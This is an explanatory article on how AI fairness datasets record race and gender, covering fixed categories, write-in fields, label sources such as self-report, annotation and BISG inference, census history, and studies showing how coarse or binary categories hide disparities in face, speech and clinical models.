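# Fixed Demographic Categories and Open Self-Described Identity Fields in AI Fairness Datasets

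## What is a demographic field for, and who decided its categories?

A fairness dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, voice recordings or loan applications, that researchers use to check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system works as well for one group of people as for another. For this check, each record needs a demographic field, which holds the social group or groups a person belongs to. The field usually covers race and gender, and some datasets add age, disability or religion. Most dataset makers use a fixed list of categories, chosen in advance, from which someone must pick, as with checkboxes. An open field instead lets people describe their identity in their own words. A write-in combines the two by adding a short open field to a fixed list for people whose answer is not on it.

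Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) found that fairness researchers use the terms "demographic attributes", "protected categories" and "sensitive features", in most cases to mean the variables over which they compute a fairness metric. By this definition, a demographic field exists so that somebody can split a system's results by group.

### The audit, step by step

A fairness audit is simple in principle. The auditor collects examples with known correct answers, labels each person with a group, runs the system, and compares its error rates across groups.

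Suppose a bank lets customers into its app by comparing a selfie with a photograph on file. An auditor gathers 1,000 attempts by genuine customers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and finds that the system wrongly rejected 16 people from each group. The overall error rate is 3.2%, which may look tolerable, but the rate is 2% for group A and 8% for group B, so members of group B are four times as likely to be locked out. The group gap is the difference between two groups in a model's error rate, or in how often it gives a favourable decision, and here it is six percentage points. Without the demographic field, the auditor could calculate only the overall rate.

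Many decisions, such as whom to interview for a job, have no known right answer to check against, so auditors compare how often each group gets the favourable result. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144. Under that law, auditors of automated hiring tools compute an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the gap between their selection rates is six percentage points and the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

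Gaps between groups are harder to measure when one group is small. With 200 people in group B, the bank's six-point gap has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. With 20 people in group B, one more rejection would move the group's error rate by five points, making the comparison nearly useless. Auditors therefore often merge small groups or leave them out. The New York law lets them exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

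Bogen separates tests of how a system treats people from tests of how it handles representations of people, such as whether an image search for "CEO" returns mostly men. Many tests of language models are of the second kind. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual datasets as containing near-identical sentences in which only the group changes. A tester might give a sentiment classifier "I am a Black woman and I love this song", then the same sentence with "White man", and see whether the score changes. Nobody has to find out what group a real person belongs to, but whoever writes the sentences still has to decide which groups to include.

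### Where a label comes from

When a dataset describes real people, its makers can get each demographic label by asking the person, having someone else judge, or estimating it from other facts.

A self-reported label is given by the person it describes. US employers and mortgage lenders must let applicants identify themselves using predefined categories, though applicants may decline. Some companies ask only a portion of their users. LinkedIn offers its US members a voluntary survey in which they can select one or more categories or write in an answer, and it may then group written answers into broader categories. Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend self-reported data because other methods are less likely to match people's own experience and can misclassify them. However, response rates to voluntary questions tend to be low, and people in some communities decline or misreport more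 often than others, so respondents may not be representative of everyone asked.

Judging produces an assigned label, one given by an annotator or a program, usually from appearance, voice or name. For example, an annotator may pick a person's race and gender from a photograph. Similarly, state law requires police officers in California to record the race, gender and age they perceive in the people they stop. At best, an assigned label captures perceived identity, the group to which others take a person to belong, which may differ from the person's own account. The size of the difference depends on the setting. Bogen cites health-care research in which observed labels had error rates as high as 66% when compared with self-reported ones, and some US agencies no longer accept observed race for this reason.

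Sometimes an auditor wants to measure perceived identity. Airbnb worked with an outside partner to label the perceived race of some of its users so it could see whether hosts accepted guests at different rates. A host who turns away a guest for seeming Black is acting on that perception, regardless of how the guest self-identifies.

Calculation comes in where asking is impossible or has failed. In US consumer credit, the law bars lenders from collecting race at all, and yet they still need to test their models for unlawful bias. A common tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the neighbourhood they live in. The method starts from the racial make-up of everyone with that surname and then adjusts it by how common each group is in the area:

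P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Take an invented case with only two groups. Of the people with a certain surname, 60% are Black and 40% are White. The person lives in an area that is home to one in every 10,000 Black Americans and three in every 10,000 White Americans. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for White, so the estimate is two-thirds White. The surname alone pointed the other way. (The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname tells you nothing further about where someone lives, which is only roughly true.)

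Inferring race from a surname and zip code produces a set of probabilities. In Bogen's example, they are 73% White, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Some analysts, including staff at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, use these probabilities directly, counting the person as 0.73 of a White borrower and 0.22 of a Black one. Others assign a person to a single category if its probability passes a threshold. Meta chose 50%, so it would classify this person as White.

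BISG is less accurate for minority groups, and its errors can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Bogen reads the research as showing that such estimates still point in the right direction often enough to be useful. Not everyone agrees that companies should make them. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) examined that dispute using data from Uber riders and drivers who had agreed to share their demographic details for research. Checking the estimates requires self-reported data of this kind.

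An auditor can also avoid labelling individuals by race. Comparing loan approvals in majority-Black and majority-White zip codes involves no claim about any applicant's race, and the finding is then about places. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from faces, they labelled photographs of parliamentarians by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. They reasoned that skin varies widely within any racial group and that racial categories differ between countries.

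### Sex and gender, race and ethnicity

The field labels "sex" and "gender" are easy to confuse. Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy, and on official documents it usually means what was recorded at birth. Gender refers to the social category a person lives in and identifies with, such as woman, man or nonbinary, and it may not match the birth record. Many datasets have a "gender" column that contains only "male" and "female".

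Race sorts people into a few broad groups that a society has come to treat as distinct, largely by appearance and descent. Ethnicity usually refers to a shared culture, language or origin, but in US federal statistics since 1980 it has meant only whether a person is Hispanic or Latino. Ancestry is where a person's ancestors came from, and nationality is the country a person belongs to, normally as a citizen. Someone born in Lima to Japanese-Peruvian parents who now holds a US passport might reasonably answer Asian for race, Hispanic for ethnicity, Japanese for ancestry and American for nationality.

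### The census and the forms that followed

The American list of racial categories (White, Black, Asian and so on) comes from the federal government, which has counted people by race in every census since the first. Pew Research Center's *Counting Race* gives the 1790 categories as free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. That list combined race with legal status because both were central to the politics of the day.

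Officials then revised the list almost continually, most often the categories for people who were both Black and White. Pew Research Center's *The changing categories the U.S. census has used to measure race* traces the changes. The 1850 census added "mulatto", at a time when some race scientists believed the children of Black and White parents were inferior and hoped census figures would support this. The 1890 census added "quadroon" and "octoroon", for people with one Black grandparent or great-grandparent. By 1930 officials had stopped making these distinctions and told census takers to record anyone of mixed Black and White descent as Negro, "no matter how small the percentage of Negro blood".

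Other categories were added and dropped as migration and public anxiety about it changed. "Chinese" became a nationwide category in 1870, after many Chinese workers had come to build the Central Pacific Railroad. "Other" was added in 1910, and the vast majority of the people counted in it were Korean, Filipino or Asian Indian. From 1920 to 1940, the census classified Asian Indians as "Hindus", whatever their religion. "Mexican" was listed as a race only in 1930. Hispanic origin was added to the full census in 1980 as a separate question, which is how the United States came to separate race from ethnicity.

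Until 1960, US census takers went door to door and decided each person's race, sometimes by appearance or by how the neighbours regarded them. All census statistics on race from before then therefore rest on what would be called assigned labels in a dataset. From 1960 people could choose their own race, and from 2000 they could choose more than one. By 2020 the form had room for White and Black respondents to write in their origins, which left the Census Bureau with a large amount of free text to sort.

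The list became a standard in 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The directive sets the categories for the census, other federal surveys and government reports. The categories follow social definitions that the public broadly accepts, and the government does not present them as biological or genetic. A 2024 revision merges the Hispanic question into the race question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. Its future is unclear because the administration has floated removing race and ethnicity from the census altogether, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026).

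Employers used much the same categories on a form called the EEO-1. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) describes the requirement, which dates from 1966. Each year, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had to report how many men and women they employed in ten broad job categories, and how many workers of each race and ethnicity. (Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2-1 in December 2026 to end the collection.) Bogen notes that when an employee declined to answer, the employer could fill in the race by observation. A single column of the form could therefore mix self-reported labels with assigned ones, and a reader of the totals could not tell them apart.

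### What fairness researchers did with the list

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that dealt with both fairness and race, all from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's leading venue. Of these, 24 mentioned race without turning it into categories, and 12 left the categories abstract, to be filled in by whoever ran the algorithm. The remaining 24 used specific categories, drawn from 14 different schemes, none of which matched the census.

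The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was Black and White. Three papers compared White with non-White people and two compared Black with non-Black. Two used skin tone. Eight papers used more than two racial categories, with nine different lists among them. All nine lists included Black and White, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. One paper reported results for seven categories, then for five, then for two, but did not make clear whether the Asian and Hispanic people missing from the five-category version had been counted as "Other" or excluded.

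Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one excluded them. Readers of the other 21 cannot tell whether a Black and White comparison counted a person with one Black and one White parent in both groups, in one or in neither. The number of people affected is growing. According to Pew Research Center's census figures, non-Hispanic Americans of two or more races rose from 1.6% of the population in 2000 to 4.1% in 2020.

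Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any justification for their racial categories, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Some reasons related to the research problem, as when researchers chose skin type because camera settings favour lighter skin. Others were based on convenience. One team kept race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had collected them that way. Another reduced race to "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms under test could handle only two values. In these two cases, a record-keeper's or programmer's choice determined which groups the audit could compare.

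Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, had already criticized researchers for adopting racial categories with little attention to their history or to whether they suit the assessment. Abdu and colleagues later provided counts. Their sample is small and comes from one conference's early years, and a single author did the classifying. They judged only what the papers stated, so a researcher with good unstated reasons would look the same as one with none. They claim nothing beyond the sample and say that the conference has since become more self-critical. They object when papers don't explain their choice of categories, but they don't treat variety as a fault in itself, since the groups that matter in a lending audit may differ from those that matter in a test of cameras. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic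 Fairness*, has since proposed CIRCSheets as a remedy. These are standard forms on which dataset and model developers record which racial categories they chose and how they sorted people into them.

Abdu and colleagues also recorded how each of the 60 papers conceived of race. Twenty-seven treated it as a legally protected class, the most common view, and only four (about 6.7%) treated it as a matter of personal identity.

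## Whom do fixed race and gender lists leave out or misplace?

A fixed list of races or genders will eventually fail to fit someone, and the data can then go wrong in two ways. Erasure happens when a group disappears from the data, because no category records it or because someone drops its members. A misfit is a recorded category that does not match how the person identifies. Small choices decide which one happens. If a non-binary person skips a male/female question and the analyst deletes incomplete records, that is erasure. If the same person ticks "female" because the form requires an answer, the record is a misfit that nobody can later tell from any other row.

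### Missing boxes and single choices

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, studied 92 image databases that researchers had used to build and test facial analysis software. Gender labels were attached to every image in 33 of them, and the labels were almost always some version of male and female. One database, PubFig, paired "male" with "attractive woman" and had no label for women in general. The only exception was RAF-DB, a database of facial expressions, which listed 5% of its faces as "unsure", a figure that reflects how often annotators had trouble choosing a label rather than anyone's gender.

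Text has a similar gap. A 2021 paper by Dev and colleagues describes a cycle in which language systems learn from text that represents only two genders, then reproduce the misgendering and erasure of non-binary people. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes this paper in its comparison of how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use the word "erasure".

The best-known gap in race lists concerns people from the Middle East and North Africa. Until its 2024 revision, the US federal standard defined White to include them, so an Egyptian American had to choose between that box and others that fitted even worse. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) lists several earlier face datasets that also merged Middle Eastern people into White, so an auditor using one of them cannot look for differences between the two groups. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) describes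 a four-category scheme common in computer vision (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian). That scheme has no category for Indigenous people of the Americas, and it is unclear where hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa should go.

Offering more gender options does not guarantee that a dataset will include people who choose them. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audited speech datasets that researchers use to test speech recognition. Two of them, Common Voice and Fairspeech, let speakers identify outside male and female, but neither contains any speech from people who did so, apparently for different reasons. No Common Voice contributor openly identified as transgender or non-binary. For Fairspeech, the paper infers that some non-binary people took part but that the final dataset excludes their recordings.

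Other lists include suitable categories but let people choose only one. Common Voice offers "male/masculine", "female/feminine", "non-binary" and "transgender" as mutually exclusive options, so a trans woman must choose between saying that she is a woman and saying that she is trans. If she picks "female/feminine", nobody can use her recording to check how well a speech recogniser works for trans women, and if she picks "transgender", her recording is left out of comparisons between women and men. Casual Conversations v2, a dataset from Meta, avoids this problem by listing "transgender woman" separately from "cis-woman" (a woman recorded as female at birth), but someone who is both a trans man and non-binary still has to pick one. Among the speech-technology datasets in the audit, only EdAcc, a collection of accented English, had a write-in field.

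Khan and Fu point out that adding racial categories won't let a dataset represent people of mixed descent if each face still gets only one category.

### Wide categories and exported ones

A category can also be too broad to serve the people it nominally fits. Khan and Fu use the label "Indian" as an example. If it refers to the country, it follows a border that politicians drew when they partitioned a colony. If it refers to the whole subcontinent, it includes people in northeast India, whom many annotators would call East Asian from their looks. The list gives annotators no rule for classifying these faces. Auditors who use the labels may also miss failures, because an error rate for South Asians averages over hundreds of ethnic groups, and a system could fail one small group badly without changing the average much.

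Lists made for one country also work poorly in others. In the United States, "Latino" separates people with roots in Latin America from other residents, a distinction US lenders and employers have reason to care about. Within Latin America, it covers nearly everybody. A Peruvian auditor would want to know whether a system fails Quechua speakers or Afro-Peruvians, and a US list does not contain those groups. The Radboud Faces Database, from the Netherlands, sorts people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", a contrast that is meaningful in a country with a large Moroccan minority but would be nearly useless in Texas.

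Some dataset makers have claimed to cover the whole world with very few categories. The documentation for MS-Celeb-1M, a large Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs that is no longer available, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and described these as all the major races in the world. Scheuerman and colleagues found no other facial analysis database that still used such terms.

### "Other", and answers that change

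Many lists end with "Other" to give everyone a valid answer. This category groups people only because no other option on the list fits them, so an error rate for "Other" doesn't describe any actual group.

MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, shows how people can end up labeled "Other". Its makers found 33 people whose recorded race differed from one photograph to another. For some, they kept the race recorded at least half the time. For others, they looked at the photographs and assigned a race if there was wide agreement. When they could not guess, as with some mixed-race people, they changed the label on every image to "Other". This has little effect on MORPH's statistics, since the database has about 55,000 faces. But the rule labels mixed-race people "Other" when strangers can't guess their race from photographs, without considering how they would describe themselves.

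The category "Other" also appears in the data behind the best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness, which concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to show that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) notes that the county had marked 343 defendants as "Other", and that few of the researchers who argued over the algorithm asked how the sheriff's office had assigned racial labels. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists about this for *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, he replied that he did not know.

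A correct label can go out of date. Hanna and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans' racial self-identification shifted with their circumstances. People whose social position rose became more likely to "lighten" themselves in their answers, and people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to "darken" themselves. This is a problem for audits, which assume that a person's race came before the outcome under study. If going to prison changes how some people answer, part of the measured difference in imprisonment between groups comes from people changing their answers after they were imprisoned.

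A dataset that recorded someone as male ten years ago no longer describes her correctly if she has since transitioned, even though nobody made a mistake at the time. Researchers on automatic gender recognition, software that guesses gender from a photograph or video, mostly ruled this possibility out. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on the subject published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern-recognition venues. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of these papers assumed that there are two genders, and more than 70% assumed that a person's gender cannot change. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% assumed that it shows in the body.

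Keyes also examined 12 papers from human-computer interaction research that had used such software, for example to study social media, and found that they made similar assumptions without discussing them. The sample leaves out less-cited venues, but the papers were so alike that Keyes thought including others was unlikely to change the result. Someone who accepts all three assumptions has no reason to ask people their gender, because the assumptions imply that a stranger could identify it just as well from a photograph.

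### Labels from appearance

Most makers of large image datasets have not asked the people pictured how they identify. They collected images from the web, often with no way to contact those people, and had annotators or software supply the labels. Because these labels are guesses, people can be misplaced even when the list includes the right category, and improving the list cannot fix this.

It is often hard to find out who guessed people's race or gender and by what rule. Of the 92 databases in the 2020 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, 34 held no information on race or gender, 25 gave only totals for the whole collection, and 33 labelled each image. All 33 labelled gender and 15 also labelled race. Only six of the 15 explained how annotators decided on race, and only four of the 33 explained how they decided on gender. Two databases both described their procedure and justified their gender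 categories. One was Buolamwini and Gebru's set of parliamentarians, which they labelled using names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. The other was IBM's Diversity in Faces, which reported gender as a score between 0 and 1, allowing for degrees but still placing everyone on a single line between male and female.

Many later researchers have relied on FairFace, and its makers, Kärkkäinen and Joo, documented their procedure. They wanted to correct the heavy over-representation of White faces in earlier datasets. They started from the US Census Bureau's groups and counted Latino as a race, on the grounds that annotators can judge it from the face. They then split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". They found very few Native Americans and Pacific Islanders and discarded both categories. That left seven race groups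 (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) and two genders.

The pictures came mainly from Flickr. The researchers labelled a first random sample of 7,125 faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, then used the results to decide where to look next. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. This was a sensible way to balance seven groups, but it also ruled out the United States, the most obvious place to find more Native Americans.

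Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and if they also disagreed, the researchers discarded the image. Finally, the researchers trained a model on the labels, ran it over the dataset, and manually checked the images where its labels differed from the workers'. The finished dataset had 108,501 images.

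This procedure seems to keep most ambiguous faces. For a hypothetical face that 40% of workers would call Latino, 30% White and 30% Middle Eastern, the chance that three workers give three different answers is 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 22%. If the second round uses the same two-out-of-three rule, the chance of failing both rounds is less than 5%. Overall, the face would be labeled Latino about 43% of the time, and White or Middle Eastern about 26% each. So the rule removes a few of the people whose looks cross the categories, and gives the rest a label that depends largely on which workers saw them. In the finished data, that label looks as certain as any other. Workers can also agree on a label that doesn't match a person's identity, as when all three take a Native American man for Latino.

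FairFace's list is flawed, but it has better coverage than earlier lists and did much more to reduce gaps in accuracy. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested models on new photographs from other sources, the accuracy of the FairFace model's gender classifications differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White people. A model trained on an older dataset, LFWA+, had a gap of 32 points between men and women.

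### Do two datasets mean the same thing by "White"?

If annotators judge race by eye, two datasets can use the same category names but assign people to them differently. Khan and Fu tested this with FairFace and three other face datasets (BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), reduced to the same four categories. They trained one classifier on each dataset to learn its unwritten rules for assigning race, then compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

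Averaged over the four datasets, agreement among the classifiers was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. It was only 0.44 on the faces that FairFace labels White. These disagreements seem to reflect real differences in the datasets' labelling rules, not just a shortage of training images. The researchers split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on different parts of the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, despite having far fewer images to learn from.

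The disagreement was also concentrated on particular people. In two of the datasets, which hold several photographs of each person, some people received the same race label from every classifier in nearly every picture, while others repeatedly received conflicting labels. To see who the second group might be, the researchers collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region that a category is supposed to cover.

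| Category | Group | Agreement | Group | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Asian | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, and that the high agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow idea of who is Black. The exact scores deserve little weight because the samples are small (27 to 49 faces per group) and the researchers picked them by hand from the web. Low agreement also does not prove that annotators held a stereotype, since some faces may be hard to place in any four-category scheme. It is well supported, however, that the label a Sardinian or Filipino face gets depends on the dataset, and that two audits with the same category names may be comparing different people.

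### What gender classifiers did with people outside the list

A classifier can only assign the categories in its training data, so categories missing from the list are also missing from products that use the classifier. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Every service that classified gender used only two gender categories. Some also gave a confidence score, which never fell below 0.5 for the chosen gender, and at least one reported two scores that added up to 1. A face that was hard to classify could therefore be labelled male or female with a low score, but it could not be labelled as neither.

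The researchers then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that the posters had chosen themselves, and ran them through the four tested services that classified gender. On average, the services were right for 98.3% of the women, 97.6% of the men, 87.3% of the trans women and 70.5% of the trans men. Amazon's service did worst on trans men, labeling 134 of the 350 as female. For photographs tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, accuracy was 0%, which, as the researchers note, was inevitable because the services could only answer male or female. One genderqueer poster had written in capital letters that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", but every service classified the photograph as female.

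People who post under #transman have chosen to be public about being trans, and they may not look like trans men in general. Some of the people under #man may also have been trans. But these problems can't explain the whole gap between an error rate of nearly 30% for #transman and about 2% for #man. The result describes products from 2019. The companies' training data were not public, so it is an inference that they contained few trans people.

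Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can avoid this limit because researchers can offer them any options. In practice, most researchers still offer two genders and an option for unclear cases. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in a collection of 400 million web images, the kind of data developers use to train such models. It used a vision-language model to sort sample images into male, female and unclear, trained a classifier on the results, and acknowledged that the labels do not cover non-binary gender.

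*Beyond Content* (2025) measured whether the grammatical gender of a word in a prompt changes the people that image generators draw. Three vision-language models labelled each image male, female or neither, and if no two agreed, the image counted as "neither". The researchers then left "neither" out of the percentages. For example, 45 male, 30 female and 25 "neither" images would be reported as 60% male and 40% female. FairFace's makers handled disagreement in much the same way.

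*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) comes closest to a current test with a third option. The researchers gave a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, the options "female", "male", "nonbinary" and "unclear". It chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 people in the images, or about one in 17,000. The researchers also checked for non-binary people in a sample of the images where the model had found no clear gender, and found mostly hidden faces, distant figures, infants and body parts. But all the images were computer-generated, so the people in them had no actual gender against which to check the labels. The low number may mean that image generators rarely produce people whom the model would label non-binary, or that the model almost always defaults to male or female. Non-binary people also have no single look, so a model that used the label more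 often might just be applying a stereotype about hair and clothes.

A better test would repeat the 2019 design with current models, on photographs of people who had stated their own gender. No such test on transgender and non-binary people seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence that uses people's own answers involves names and human judgement. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) classified 5,670 computer science academics by gender, using their names first and having people look at a photograph if the name was too uncertain. The researchers checked the method on 811 academics who had answered a survey. It mislabelled none of the women, two of the men, and all 15 of the non-binary respondents. The human coders had recognised three of those 15 as non-binary from their photographs, but the method had already labelled them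 as men or women from their names. Because the method was right for 98% of respondents overall, most users would be satisfied with its accuracy unless they broke the figure down by gender.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that new labels alone will not stop gender lists from leaving out or misplacing people, because gender is a matter of self-identification. It proposes that the people a system classifies should be able to correct it.

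### The labels in current use

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still build audits on labels that strangers assigned years earlier. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, tested four models from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families, which score how well an image matches a text. For each of 33 health-care jobs, they took the 100 FairFace images that best matched a prompt such as "Photo of a dentist". Depending on the model, men made up 1% to 10% of the images matched to nurses and 88% to 95% of those matched to ambulance drivers. Gaps this large would remain even if many faces were mislabelled.

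The race results depend more on the list. The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even split, which for race means one-seventh of the images from each FairFace group. By that standard, a model is perfectly balanced when Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people together make up three-sevenths of the images and Native Americans make up none. Merging the three Asian groups would change the even split and give the same model a different score.

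Other studies treat the labels as correct answers. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) graded models on how well they reproduced FairFace's race, gender and age labels, so a model scored well by agreeing with the Mechanical Turk workers. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) is more careful with an older dataset, which contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities and records gender as a single yes-or-no attribute called "Male". The audit treats this as perceived gender, warns that the documentation has little on who assigned the labels or how they settled unclear cases, and draws no conclusions about non-binary people. This acknowledges the limits of the data but still leaves out people who don't fit the labels.

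### Is race one variable?

The failures so far might seem to call for a longer and more careful list. Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, with the idea that race is a column in a table. Benthall and Haynes set out the usual definitions of fairness, among them demographic parity, which requires a system to give a favourable decision equally often to two groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

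Here Ŷ is the system's decision and A is the person's group. The formula works only if each person has a single value of A that is known beforehand and serves every purpose. Swapping the group labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the formula, so it doesn't show which group has been harmed by slavery or segregation. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* objects to both features, arguing that fairness researchers reduce race to a single variable with a few values and then treat the groups as interchangeable.

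As an alternative, Hanna and colleagues borrow a set of distinctions from the sociologist Wendy Roth. Racial identity is what people call themselves when nobody limits their answer, and self-classification is the box they tick on a form. Observed race is what others take them to be, while reflected race is what they believe others take them to be. Phenotype covers physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. One woman might describe herself as Afro-Dominican, tick "Hispanic" on a form, and look Black to a police officer. All three are true, but they suit different purposes, and an audit of police stops needs the officer's perception. If it uses the form, it counts her stop as Hispanic and may understate the disparity for Black people. Self-identification is a better guide to how people vote or whom they know.

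Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a status that institutions assign and maintain. Neighbourhoods, schools and employers sort people by race, the separated groups get different opportunities, and the resulting differences make the categories look natural. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because a system that ignores race will learn the existing inequality from its data and pass it on, while one that uses racial categories, even to correct the inequality, helps preserve them. Benthall and Haynes propose having software search housing patterns and social networks for segregated groups, without data on anyone's race, and then applying fairness corrections between those groups.

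Hanna and colleagues accept this criticism of racial categories but reject replacing them with groups derived from housing segregation. They argue that people do sort one another by race, so a measure that replaces race with something race-like misses the cause of the harm. The new groups may also make little sense in a study of courts or hiring, and readers will take them for races, as customers of ancestry tests already do with their results. These are strong objections to dropping racial categories altogether, but they do not rule out the method for a study of housing.

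Both sides therefore keep some form of grouping, because without groups nobody can show a disparity. Khan and Fu have doubts about racial labels, but they also say that measuring fairness in practice requires reference to groups that exist in the world. Some evidence also favours short lists. Howell and Emerson, cited by Hanna and colleagues, compared five ways to measure race in the United States and found that a five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others. COMPAS did not use race as an input. ProPublica could show that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants only because a sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race, by a method that nobody has been able to describe.

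## How does a badly fitting category distort a fairness measurement?

ProPublica's figures for Black and White defendants depended on the quality of the sheriff's labels, and any audit that splits results by a demographic field depends on its labels too. A badly fitting category can hide one group's errors in an average, mix them into another group's, or remove them from the count.

### Averaging

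In a hypothetical category of 1,000 people, a face-matching system wrongly rejects 2% of 800 people and 12% of the other 200. These 40 errors (16 + 24) give the category an error rate of 4%. If a second category also has an error rate of 4%, the auditor reports no gap, although the 200 people are six times as likely to be wrongly rejected as the other 800.

In general, if a share *w* of a category has error rate *e₂* and everyone else has *e₁*, the category's rate is

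(1 − w)e₁ + we₂

This exceeds *e₁* by w(e₂ − e₁), so the fewer people the system serves badly, the less they raise the published rate. If the example had 20 such people instead of 200, the category's rate would be 2.2%.

The best-documented real case comes from a Boston emergency department. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used records of 418,000 visits by patients who had reported their race either broadly ("Asian") or more specifically ("Asian - Chinese"), so they could score the same predictions by four broad groups and by 26 finer ones. They trained models to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within three days. They judged each model on four measures of performance. In nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance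 varied more between the finer groups inside a broad group than between the four broad groups.

For all three outcomes, the models did significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole, the group in which the hospital's coding placed them. Only 820 of the 126,000 White patients were Brazilian, too few to shift the White average noticeably. The hospital admitted Brazilians less often than other White patients, so the model underestimated their risk and missed more of those who needed admission. Part of the gap may arise because the performance measure used here tends to be lower when an outcome is rarer. But the finer groups also differed on a measure that doesn't have this tendency.

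Small groups give noisier estimates, which could exaggerate the variation between them. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the finer ones, and the pattern remained. But the data come from a single hospital, and 92% of the White patients gave only the broad label, so the study provides little evidence about differences among most of them.

More recent studies are less directly relevant to race categories. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to search chest X-rays for unlabelled subgroups. It found some on which a diagnostic model was right less than 60% of the time, against about 90% for most. No subgroup defined by recorded attributes had accuracy that low. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also found larger gaps between discovered subgroups than between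 recorded ones. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, perhaps partly because the disease was much more common in some subgroups than in others. The subgroups in the 2025 study followed visible features of the images rather than sex, age or ethnicity, so a longer list of races would not have revealed them.

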